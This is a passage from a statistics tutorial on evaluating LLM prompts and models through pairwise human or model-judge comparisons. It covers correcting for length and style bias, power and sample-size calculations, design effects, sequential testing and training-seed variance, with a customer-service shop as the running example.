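- In the third row, s is ln(65/35) = 0.62, which is 0.34 more than in the second, so γ_list is 0.34.

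With both z values at zero, s is −0.08 and the variant's expected win rate is 48%, compared with 57% in the raw result. So the variant's lead came entirely from pairs in which its reply was longer.

Real replies differ in length by varying amounts, so the regression finds the best fit rather than an exact solution. The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one. Here it depends entirely on only 100 pairs of equal length, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 38% to 58%. If every reply from the variant were twice as long as the baseline's, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the prompt.

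Style control can change which system comes first. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a reference model from NVIDIA led the best agent-trained model 1,182 to 1,161, which corresponds to a 53% win rate. After style control, the ratings were 1,094 and 1,095, respectively. When Li and colleagues first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added terms for emoji and tone, which lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. In Scale AI's ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth after a correction for length alone.

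The shop can't use the γ values from any of these leaderboards, because they vary from one set of votes to another. Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than formatting. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, list items and bold type had larger coefficients than length. In the second round, a few days later and with retrained models, length had the largest coefficient and the one for bold type was negligible.

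### When the correction removes real merit

Suppose the variant's replies are longer because they include the refund deadline. The reviewers are right to prefer them, but the regression has no term for deadlines, so it attributes part of the benefit to length and the correction removes that part. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps may be both longer and better. Formatting can also improve a reply, since a customer who has to do five things in order is better off with a numbered list.

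Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting a ranking for style brings it closer to independent tests of ability, as it should if style only misleads voters. Correcting for formatting lowered the rank correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, though each difference was small enough to be chance. On the broadest benchmark, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and 0.635 after also correcting for length and language.

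This is weak evidence against style control, because the benchmarks covered between 10 and 38 of the 116 models and mostly don't measure how helpful a chat answer is. But it doesn't support the idea that the corrected ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

The correction can also fail to remove all of the effect of style. Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the votes on its model and three more days of training. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lengthened its model's median answer from 61 tokens to 508. The model had been 207 points behind the NVIDIA reference model, and afterward it was 35 points behind, even with style control. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the longer answers were more useful or the regression underestimated how much people like length.

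The shop's corrected 48% therefore doesn't mean the variant is worse. Customers will receive its replies at full length, and the raw 57% estimates how often reviewers prefer them in that form. The correction only shows that the team needs to find out what the extra words contain.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

Regression uses existing replies, in which length, lists and useful content often go together. In a controlled rewrite, someone changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, so any change in reviewers' choices must come from that feature.

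This is easiest with formatting. A program can remove bold type and list markers from the variant's replies without changing the words, and reviewers can then compare the plain and formatted versions. Soumik's 57% for human reviewers comes from a test of this kind. With only 60 judgments, it is consistent with no preference, but it also suggests that formatting alone has a modest effect on people. The shop can also remove the formatting from both the variant's and the baseline's replies and repeat the comparison. If the variant keeps its lead, formatting wasn't the reason for it.

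Length is harder to change without changing the content. One member of the shop's team can list every fact and step in a long reply and cut everything else. A colleague can then check that nothing on the list is missing from the trimmed reply. If reviewers prefer the original to the trimmed reply, they like the padding, or perhaps the kind words that were cut with it. If the trimmed reply still beats the baseline, the variant has better content, and the team can ask for the same content in fewer words.

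Changing how confident a reply sounds often changes what it means. "Your refund will arrive on Friday" and "Your refund should arrive by Friday" are different promises, and only one of them may be true. Instructions about tone can also change the facts in a reply, so Hosking and colleagues had to check their answers for errors again. The team should also recheck any reply it rewrites.

A rewrite shows what caused a preference but not whether the preference is good. If reviewers like the numbered list, someone still has to decide whether it helps customers follow the steps.

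### Checking a suspicious win

The team can start by plotting wins against length difference, which needs no new judgments. It sorts the 300 pairs by relative length difference, splits them into five groups of 60 and plots the variant's win rate in each. With groups this small, each rate can be off by about 13 points, so only a clear slope means much. The team should check the win rate where the lengths are about equal, and whether the rate falls again for the longest replies. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until answers began to repeat themselves. If the longer reply usually wins in the A/A test too, reviewers favour length (or whatever comes with it) even when the prompt hasn't changed.

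If the plot shows a slope, the next step is to compare replies of similar length. The team can generate several replies to each message with both prompts, then pick the two closest in length, one from each prompt, say within 10%. This selects unusually short replies from the variant and unusually long ones from the baseline, so the comparison can help explain the original win but shouldn't replace the original result. Reviewers who haven't seen the original pairs should judge the new ones.

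Finally, to test whether reviewers are missing errors, the team can randomly assign half the reviewers to check both replies against the shop's policy before they choose, while the other half choose first as usual. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores matched the errors more closely when they had looked for errors first. A team would normally avoid influencing reviewers like this, but this test is meant to measure that influence.

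Reviewers should highlight the false sentence and the line of the policy it contradicts, rather than just tick a box. Hosking and colleagues found that people marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, apparently because a bad answer seemed more likely to be wrong. If the variant wins 60% of comparisons among reviewers who choose before checking and 45% among those who check first, the highlighted sentences will show the team which promises the assistant should stop making.

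## Working out how many judgments are needed

Suppose the shop's team compares its 300-word prompt with the 1,200-word one on 30 messages, and the short prompt wins 19 times with no ties. That 63% win rate is weak evidence that the short prompt is better, because a fair coin lands heads at least 19 times in about one out of ten sets of 30 flips.

A *significance test* measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. By convention, a result passes if this happens less than 5% of the time. The usual version is two-sided, which means that it counts lopsided results in both directions, because the team would also have taken notice if the old prompt had won 19 times. Thirty coin flips can come out in 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) equally likely ways, of which about 23 million contain 21 or more heads. That is 2.1%, or 4.3% when counting tails as well:

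| Wins out of 30 | Chance of at least that many heads | Chance in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 21 | 2.1% | 4.3% |

So the short prompt has to win 21 of the 30 pairs, or 70%, to pass.

The 5% limits how often a worthless change passes, but it doesn't measure the test's *power*, which is how often a good change passes. With 50 pairs, the short prompt needs 33 wins, because a fair coin produces a result at least as lopsided as 32 out of 50 about 6.5% of the time and one at least as lopsided as 33 about 3.3% of the time. If reviewers truly prefer the short prompt in 60% of pairs, it will win 30 of the 50 on average, and its chance of reaching 33, from the binomial distribution, is 24%. With 30 pairs, its chance of reaching the 21 wins it needs is only 18%.

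A team that runs such a test will therefore miss this improvement about three times out of four. When the prompt passes, its observed win rate will be at least 66%, so the team will overestimate the improvement.

### A formula for the number of judgments

The observed win rate varies by chance around the true one. With *n* independent decisive judgments and a true win rate near 50%, its standard error (the typical size of this variation) is about 1/(2√n). To pass a two-sided 5% test, the observed margin has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. For it to get there 90% of the time, the true margin δ has to be another 1.28 standard errors higher:

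δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for *n* gives

n ≈ 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28, and the 2.63 becomes 1.96.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive judgments for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 545 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments. The formula is a good approximation. It gives 117 judgments for detecting a 65% win rate with the same significance and power. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether model judges favour their own medical answers, calculated about 114.

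The table counts only decisive judgments, so ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If a quarter of comparisons end in a tie, getting 731 decisive judgments takes about 975 comparisons. The numbers also apply only to a single test of one variant. Testing ten variants makes it more likely that at least one will look better by chance, as the section on overfitting discusses.

The formula also gives the smallest margin a team can detect with 90% power, which is about 1.62/√*n* for *n* decisive judgments. The shop's 200 development prompts would give about 150 decisive judgments, enough to detect a true win rate of 63% or more. A prompt with a true win rate of 56% would pass that test only 28% of the time.

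### How close real comparisons are

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee examined how often margins are this small, using public votes on chat, images and code. The chat data came from Chatbot Arena, where 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes each. The median margin for these pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26 judgments to detect, but six pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less.

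The margin was this small in 14.2% of image comparisons, and in 41% of code comparisons even though voters could run the programs. Both figures are much rougher because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. A model that truly wins 70% of the time will still get four to six of ten votes about a third of the time, which makes the two models look close. Each image comparison covered two models on a single prompt, so the 14.2% doesn't show how often two image models are close overall.

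For 90% power, the formula gives 263 judgments at a margin of exactly 0.10, whereas Lee writes that margins of up to 0.10 imply at least 500. The 500 comes from the median margin of the six close chat pairs, which was 0.072. Pairs in this group therefore need at least 263 judgments and typically about 500, although six pairs are limited evidence of what is typical.

These comparisons were mostly between different models, and people had voted on them often, partly because the differences were clear. A developer who rewrites a few lines of a prompt will probably see smaller margins.

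#### Spending the judgments cleverly

A team may be able to get by with fewer judgments if it concentrates them on certain types of prompt. Lee examines a two-stage scheme in which reviewers first judge a few pairs for every type, and the team then uses its remaining judgments on the types with the largest margins. Lee proves that when the difference is spread evenly across types, no such scheme does substantially better than judging each type in proportion to its share. The scheme can help if a few types account for most of the difference.

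Lee tried it by replaying existing votes. On Chatbot Arena, it didn't on average improve the chance of detecting a difference, and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated questions, it raised the average chance from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models, but most pairs didn't benefit.

Even where the scheme works, it doesn't measure overall preference. The shop might use its remaining judgments on complaints, find that the short prompt clearly loses there, and drop it even though customers prefer it overall.

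Lee is more hopeful about curated prompts. Preferences between the same two models varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, and Lee concludes that this is why differences are easier to detect on MT-Bench. But nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so the Arena figure mixes differences between prompts with ordinary disagreement between voters. Lee could separate the two for MT-Bench, and adding the voters' disagreement back into that figure would cut the ratio to roughly 1.3. The margins weren't larger on MT-Bench either, with a median of 0.285 compared with 0.321 on Arena, though these figures come from different sets of model pairs.

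Prompts on which two versions behave differently should reveal a difference with fewer judgments. But the margin measured on such prompts overstates the margin on ordinary customer messages, so it is a poor basis for planning a comparison on ordinary messages.

### Planning from the smallest improvement worth having

To use the formula, the team needs a value for δ before running the comparison. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 gives a requirement of 731 judgments.

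A win rate from 50 judgments has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 6-point margin being measured. The 56% came from 28 wins. The same calculation would have given 183 judgments with 31 wins and about 6,600 with 26. A team that goes ahead only after an encouraging pilot will usually have overestimated the margin, so it will collect too few judgments.

In Lee's data, margins from the first 50 votes agreed well with the final ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). But most of those margins were so large that an error of 7 points hardly mattered. When the comparison is between two versions of one prompt, an error of that size can be larger than the whole difference between them.

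*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) separates two uses of the formula. A team that chooses the margin in advance can calculate how large a test to run. If it uses the observed margin instead, it learns only how large a test would have to be to detect a gap of that size. For planning, the shop should therefore set the margin to the smallest improvement that would change its decision.

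Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant search the help pages twice, which doubles the cost of a reply. The team decides the extra cost is worthwhile only if reviewers prefer the new replies at least 55% of the time. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,050 decisive judgments, or 1,400 comparisons if a quarter of them are ties. At a minute each, that is 23 hours of reviewing. If that is too long, the team can aim to detect a 60% win rate instead, which takes about six hours but will often miss smaller improvements. A pilot is still useful for estimating how long a comparison takes and how many end in a tie.

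### Why three reviewers on 100 prompts don't make 300 judgments

The formula assumes independent judgments. If Ana, Ben and a third colleague each judge the same 100 pairs, the team's 300 judgments are not all independent. When the short prompt produces a bad reply to a message about a broken lamp, all three will probably reject it. The second and third rejections add little, because they concern the same message and the team wants to know how the prompt does on customer messages in general.

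The *design effect* measures how much this matters. It is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgments per prompt and ρ is the correlation between judgments on the same prompt. If knowing Ana's choice says nothing about Ben's, ρ is 0. If they always agree, ρ is 1. For three reviewers and a ρ of 0.4:

- the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8
- the 300 judgments are worth 300 / 1.8 ≈ 167 independent ones

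In a close contest, Cohen's kappa for answers coded as "new" and "old" is a reasonable estimate of ρ. Adding reviewers to the same prompts soon stops helping much. With 100 prompts and ten reviewers per prompt, the 1,000 judgments would give about as much information as 217 independent ones, and adding more reviewers could never raise that figure above 250. Using 300 different prompts with one reviewer each avoids this loss.

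Correcting for dependence between judgments can change the decision. Suppose the short prompt wins 168 of the 300 judgments, or 56%. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the true win rate would be about 50.4% to 61.6%, and the prompt would just pass. Multiplying the standard error by √1.8 widens the interval to about 48.5% to 63.5%, so the prompt fails.

Judgments from the same person can also be correlated. If ten reviewers judge 25 pairs each, and each has a slight preference for short or long replies, the correlation ρ between one reviewer's judgments might be 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, and 250 judgments give about as much information as 114 independent ones. Lee reports that correlation was negligible on Chatbot Arena, but only checked for correlation within prompts, almost none of which appeared twice for the same pair of models. A team with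 a fixed set of prompts and a small panel can't rely on that finding.

When questions come in large groups, even a small correlation within each group can greatly increase the number needed. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap between the models ranked fourth and fifth. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a within-subject correlation of only 0.036 raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

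Whether to apply such a correction depends on what the team wants to conclude. The shop's four message categories cover everything its customers ask about, so it can weight them rather than treat them as a sample of possible categories. But its reviewers and customers are samples from larger groups.

#### Resampling by prompt

A team doesn't have to estimate ρ to get a correct interval. It can use a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the whole comparison with a new draw of messages:

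1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all three reviewers' judgments together.
3. Calculate the win rate from these judgments.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the win rates. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

Drawing individual judgments instead of prompts would wrongly treat the judgments as independent again. If some customers wrote several of the messages, the program should draw customers. To allow for differences between reviewers, it can also draw reviewers at random, though with only ten of them the result will be rough.

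None of this matters much when one version is far ahead. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had three people compare a small model's answers before and after further training, on the same 150 prompts. The three reviewers preferred the trained version on 77, 82 and 68 prompts and the earlier version on 15, 17 and 12, with ties on the rest. Counting each prompt once, by majority, gives 76 wins and 13 losses, a win rate of 85% excluding ties. The researchers say their check wasn't statistically powered, but they had enough prompts, since a win rate 35 points above 50% takes about 21 independent judgments to detect. The reviewers are the weaker part of the evidence, because there were only three and all were recruited internally.

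For more complicated plans, simulation is easier than a formula. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) planned an experiment in which listeners would rank 24 systems that turn recordings into sheet music. It simulated the experiment with different numbers of listeners and found that 80 would recover the ranking reliably enough at least 90% of the time. The actual study collected 3,180 judgments from 106 listeners. The shop can simulate results for a prompt whose true win rate is 56%, with realistic ties and reviewers who differ in taste. It can then run its planned analysis on 1,000 such data sets and count how often the prompt passes.

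### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the new prompt passes can save money on reviewing, but it makes a significant result by luck more likely. Suppose the team plans 1,000 decisive judgments and runs the usual 5% test after every 200. If reviewers have no preference, the chance that at least one of the five tests gives a significant result, for or against the new prompt, is about 14%. Testing after every judgment raises that chance further. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control systems, describes uncorrected early stopping as the basis of many common forms of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it produces a significant result.

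One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend this for comparing models, using a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 and that medical trials still use. With five looks, each test uses a significance threshold of about 1.6% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The new prompt then needs 118 wins instead of 115 after 200 judgments, and 539 instead of 532 after 1,000. To keep 90% power, the team has to be prepared to collect about a fifth more judgments than in a test with a single look, but it will often stop much earlier if the new prompt is much better.

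Arviv and colleagues tested the method on stored benchmark scores for models that process images and text. It usually skipped at least 60% of the examples when two models were more than two points apart, but typically needed all of them when the gap was less than 1.2 points. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that close models may require almost the full benchmark. Two versions of one prompt often perform similarly, so the shop should plan for the full number of judgments and not count on stopping early.

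Arviv and colleagues also describe rules for giving up on a comparison early, either when a worthwhile improvement has become unlikely or when the difference is clearly too small to matter. Dropping a new prompt early can't lead the team to accept a bad one, but it will occasionally lead them to reject a good one.

#### A test that allows any number of looks

If a team can't plan when it will check the results, perhaps because reviewers may quit or the budget may run out, it can use a test that works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary €1 and, before each judgment, bets a fifth of its current money that the new prompt will win. Each win multiplies the money by 1.2, and each loss by 0.8. If the two prompts are equally good, these bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. So the team can check its total after every judgment and declare the new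 prompt better as soon as it has €20.

If the new prompt truly wins 60% of the time, this takes roughly 150 judgments on average, though about one run in ten takes more than 300. If it truly wins only 53% of the time, betting a fifth each time is too much. The bettor slowly loses money, and the test will probably never pass. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether models understand stock price charts, therefore uses a stake that adapts to the results so far. Its threshold is the same (one divided by the significance level), and the result remains valid if the evaluation stops because the budget ran out.

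On the MMLU-Pro data, Kotawala found that a test that allows checking the results at any time needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at a fixed size. A team that collects judgments in batches is better off checking at a few scheduled points. In either kind of test, each prompt should count once, so three judgments on the same message have to be combined into one data point.

Stopping early also exaggerates the win rate. If the team stops after 200 judgments, the new prompt's measured win rate will be at least 59%, even if its true rate is 55%. The test supports the claim that reviewers prefer the new prompt, but the margin will probably be smaller when the team repeats the comparison.

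### Using a model judge to choose which pairs people read

A model judge can make the same number of human judgments more useful. Suppose the shop has both prompts' replies to 10,000 messages and enough money for people to judge 250 pairs. A model judge first scores all 10,000 pairs and favours the new prompt in 6,000. People agree with the model judge 80% of the time, whichever prompt it favours, so the new prompt's true win rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%.

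In a random sample of 250 pairs, the share from the first group varies by chance, which shifts the win rate. The team can prevent this by drawing exactly 150 pairs from the first group and 100 from the second. This lowers the standard error from 3.1 to 2.5 points, the same as judging about 385 randomly chosen pairs. Only people's answers count towards the win rate, so a biased model judge makes the grouping less useful but doesn't bias the result.

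In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on three public sets of human preferences, with two models as judges. They sorted pairs into ten groups by score and drew the same share from each. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large, so for a large pool of pairs, grouping is equivalent to collecting 7% to 62% more human judgments. The gain was smallest on Chatbot Arena votes. It will probably also be small when comparing two versions of one prompt, since model judges do poorly on near-ties.

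Liu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, using the scores to correct the final average. Even with the best possible correction, which a real team couldn't know, the error fell by only another 1% to 5%.

Having people judge more pairs where the model judge's confidence was low helped in some cases and made results worse in others. In a separate test of whether sources supported a system's answers, the model judge's confidence was very high for its highest-scoring group, so the method gave that group five human judgments instead of 25. People rejected 23% of the answers in that group, and the error for that system rose by 72%. Using a pilot to allocate the judgments could also make the intervals unreliable. For some systems, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 75% of the time.

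Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the simple version, with five to ten groups, or fewer if there are few human judgments. With 100 judgments spread over 40 groups, most groups in one of their data sets got only two. The method also estimates the win rate for the shop's pool of messages, and a pool of only 300 may differ from what customers ask next month, however well the team samples from it.

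### "No difference found" and "no difference"

If the short prompt wins 50 of 100 decisive comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Reviewers could still considerably prefer either prompt, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally good. Lee argues that many inconclusive human evaluations were too small to show a difference, and recommends reporting them that way.

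The same applies to benchmarks with thousands of questions. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that 11 had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power, including every comparison with a gap of two points or less. In one of them, with about 10,000 questions, two standard tests gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054, so the choice of test determined whether the gap counted as significant at the 5% level. Kotawala stresses that an unresolved gap doesn't mean the models are equal.

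To show that two versions are about equally good, a team has to decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate. The short prompt is cheaper to run, so the shop might keep it as long as its true win rate is at least 45%. The lower end of the interval has to be above 45% to show this. A result of 50 out of 100 doesn't meet this standard, but 500 out of 1,000 does, because its interval runs from about 47% to 53%. If reviewers have no preference, the team needs about 1,050 decisive judgments for a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the same number it would need to detect a five-point improvement.

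## Using comparisons to tune prompts, training data and hyperparameters

A team tuning a system runs many comparisons in a row and uses each result to decide what to try next. The best use of reviewers' time depends on what the team is changing. A new prompt takes minutes to write and is easy to undo. A new training set requires a training run, and randomness in that run also affects the outputs. A new hyperparameter value often changes the outputs so little that reviewers can't see the difference.

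### Prompts are cheap to write and expensive to judge

A developer can write ten versions of the shop's prompt in an afternoon. Comparing each of them with the current prompt on 200 messages takes 2,000 comparisons, or about 33 hours at one minute each. Each extra version also makes it more likely that the best score is partly luck, which the next section discusses.

The team should discard most versions before anyone compares them. Reading 20 replies from each version is enough to find the versions that ignore an instruction, and a program can find those that quote wrong refund amounts. Each remaining version should test a different idea, because comparing ten wordings of one instruction will mostly produce ties.

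A small comparison can be enough to act on when the choice is easy to reverse, as it is when changing a prompt or switching between two finished models. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a team choosing between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models summarised ten applications, and three reviewers judged each pair of summaries blind. GPT-4o got 21 of the 30 votes and won the majority on eight of the ten applications. If each application were equally likely to go to either model, GPT-4o would win at least eight about 5% of the time. That is decent evidence for so little work, but the team then used GPT-4o for all its tasks, although the reviewers had only seen summaries of one kind of application.

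### Training data and the luck of a single run

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a small model (continues its training) on 5,000 replies its staff wrote. It then removes the 1,000 sloppiest replies, trains again from the same starting point, and finds that reviewers prefer the second model 56% of the time. The cleaner data may be the reason, or it may be chance, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. A number called the *seed* determines these choices, so changing only the seed produces a different model.

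Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they treated disappointing accuracy as a problem with their data and built five more training sets. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had interpreted, and repeating the run overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

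They calculated how many runs per recipe would detect a real difference, with a formula much like the one for judgments:

runs per recipe ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest single-run effect (6.3 points) with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each recipe. But σ is estimated from only three runs, so its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model from the bad run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, so it may have reasoned better than its score suggests. All three models reasoned in Greek equally reliably, so a recipe that is unstable in one respect can be stable in another.

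The average of several runs doesn't always describe them well. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), most runs of one recipe for a small classifier scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the acceptable level, and several of those did little better than chance. The average lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. A developer who retrains every month would want to know the failure rate more than the average.

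Other results are more reassuring. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that win rates averaged over three training runs were close to those from a single run. In *InstructReplay* (2026), a method for teaching a model new facts without harming its other abilities beat the two strongest competing methods in 35 of 36 run-by-run comparisons, although some scores varied considerably between runs. A single run per recipe can be enough when the difference between recipes is large, but removing a fifth of the shop's training replies probably won't make a large difference.

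None of these four studies used human preferences, so it isn't clear how much a human win rate varies between training runs. The shop can find out by training twice on the same data and having reviewers compare the two models, which is a version of the A/A test.

#### Dividing the judgments among several runs

Suppose training luck shifts a model's true win rate against a fixed baseline by a standard deviation of 5 points. With *k* training runs and *n* independent decisive judgments split evenly among them, the standard error of the recipe's average win rate is

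√(0.05² / k + 1 / (4n))

| Training runs | Judgments per run | Total judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 120 | 600 | 3.0 points |

Training three models and keeping the original number of judgments helps much more than collecting ten times as many judgments on one model. The extra judgments barely help because they give a more precise measurement of a single training run, whose result depends partly on chance. If the baseline is also a recipe that the team will train again, it needs several runs too.

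This matters when the team wants to know which data to use in future. If it only wants to choose which of two finished models to ship, one run of each is fine, since a model that turned out well by luck is still good.

*Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) tested a new mix of training data for a Tamil language model, using two seeds. The mix clearly improved translation into Tamil. Averaged over the seeds, a model judge rated 39.7% of chat replies usable with the new mix and 39.2% with the old one. The new mix was 4.3 points worse with one seed, so it must have been about 5 points better with the other. Either run alone would have given a clear but wrong answer about chat. The team adopted the new mix and continued training from one of the pilot runs.

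#### A random subset as the rival

When a team selects the best part of its data, it should also train a model on a random part of the same size. Otherwise it can't tell whether the selection helped or whether any set of that size would have done as well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored their examples for signs of real reasoning, such as noticing and correcting a mistake, and trained a model on the top 15,607. They predicted it would beat a model trained on 15,607 random examples by more than 2 points, but it scored 69.5 and the other scored 69.0. Their runs varied too much to rule out a 2-point benefit, but the result gives no reason to bother with the selection. The shop could likewise remove 1,000 replies at random, train a model on the rest, and have reviewers compare it with the one trained on the cleaned set.

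### Hyperparameters and when to stop training

Neighbouring values of a hyperparameter usually give nearly equal results, especially near the best value. If quality falls with the square of the distance from the best value, halving that distance cuts the preference margin to a quarter, and detecting the smaller margin takes 16 times as many judgments. The shop should therefore try widely spaced values first. Reviewers may notice the difference between very low and very high randomness in the assistant's wording, but they are unlikely to notice the difference between settings of 0.6 and 0.7.

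Automatic measures should do most of the screening. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open family of language models, describes trying five learning rates for fine-tuning the largest model, then training again at the best one with a different seed. *Command A* describes an even larger search. Cohere trained separate expert models for different skills and merged them by averaging their parameters, using weights its researchers chose by hand. Evaluating each merged model took far more computing than creating it. The researchers used about 500 automatic measures to develop the final model, then adjusted it to human preferences in a last phase of training.

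Relying on an automatic measure can also lead developers to choose a worse model, and *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example. The researchers fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs (passes through the data). They would normally have stopped where perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was lowest. But perplexity didn't track the quality of the answers, so they used 50 held-out prompts to choose checkpoints (saved copies of the model) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. *LIMA* calls this manual selection and doesn't describe a blind side-by-side procedure, so it is evidence for reading outputs more than for comparing them in pairs.

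Kumaresan and colleagues had a similar problem three years later and did use a blind comparison. They had fine-tuned a model for three epochs and had to choose which epoch to continue from, but couldn't separate them by loss on held-out text (closely related to perplexity). A model judge rated 52 of 100 replies usable after the first epoch, 48 after the second and 45 after the third, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Kumaresan, a native Tamil speaker, then compared epochs 1 and 3 on 30 prompts without knowing which was which. Epoch 3 won 17 to 8, with five ties, so the team continued from it.

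That result is also weak, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided about 11% of the time, and one person made every judgment. It is interesting mainly because the person and the model judge leaned in opposite directions. The team had to continue from some checkpoint, so acting on weak evidence was reasonable, but it would have been less reasonable to conclude that a third epoch generally improves a Tamil chat model.

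Their model judge was also noisy. In four passes over the same 100 saved replies, it rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. Yet the team chose a learning rate because it scored 43.2 on a chat test, against 40.3 for a rate twice as high. They had fixed the selection rule in advance, which kept anyone from picking a favourite. With a gap this small, the shop would have reason to let people compare the last two candidates, and to keep the current setting if they can't see a difference either.

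### Where published comparisons changed a decision

Model reports often include human comparisons, but most of them describe a finished model. Chinese laboratories commonly use a format called GSB, for "good, same, bad", in which a reviewer says whether the new system's output is better than the other one's, about equal or worse. The usual score is

GSB = (good − bad) / (good + same + bad)

*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) calls the formula "Net Gain", and *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) calls it "ΔGSB". The score equals 2δ times the share of decisive comparisons. The shop's first result, with 84 wins, 66 losses and 50 ties, gives a GSB of +9%. *Proactive Guidance* explicitly counts equally bad outputs as "same", so a score near zero can mean that both systems are good or that both are bad.

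*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) used GSB with 1,000 prompts and more than 100 professional evaluators. It reports that the image generator led its previous version by 14.10% and a rival, Seedream 4.0, by 1.17%. If these are ordinary GSB scores, the smaller lead amounts to about 12 more wins than losses per 1,000 comparisons, which could easily be chance. A reader who mistook 1.17% for an ordinary win rate would think the model lost almost every comparison with Seedream 4.0.

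The following table separates comparisons that decided something from those that only described the result:

| Source | What people judged | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Checkpoints of one model, 50 prompts | Chose when to stop training |
| Kumaresan and colleagues | Epochs 1 and 3, 30 prompts | Chose where to continue training |
| *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* | Two models, 10 applications | Chose the model |
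| Zhou and colleagues | The finished model and five others, 300 prompts | Reported |
| Weng and colleagues | A model before and after training, 150 prompts | Reported |
| *Command A* | The finished model and its rivals in nine languages, about 100 prompts | Reported |
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | The finished model and four others, 1,000 prompts | Reported |

Among the seven entries, the comparisons that decided something were all small, and the large ones came when the model was finished. Seven entries can't show what laboratories do in general, and companies have little reason to publish the comparisons that made them drop a variant. Companies do spend heavily on such data. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid service, which gives laboratories and other companies analyses based on its users' judgments, reached annualised revenue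 of $100 million in eight months. A shop that can collect 1,000 judgments should keep some for the end, but it will gain more from those it collects while it can still change the assistant.

### Ranking several variants

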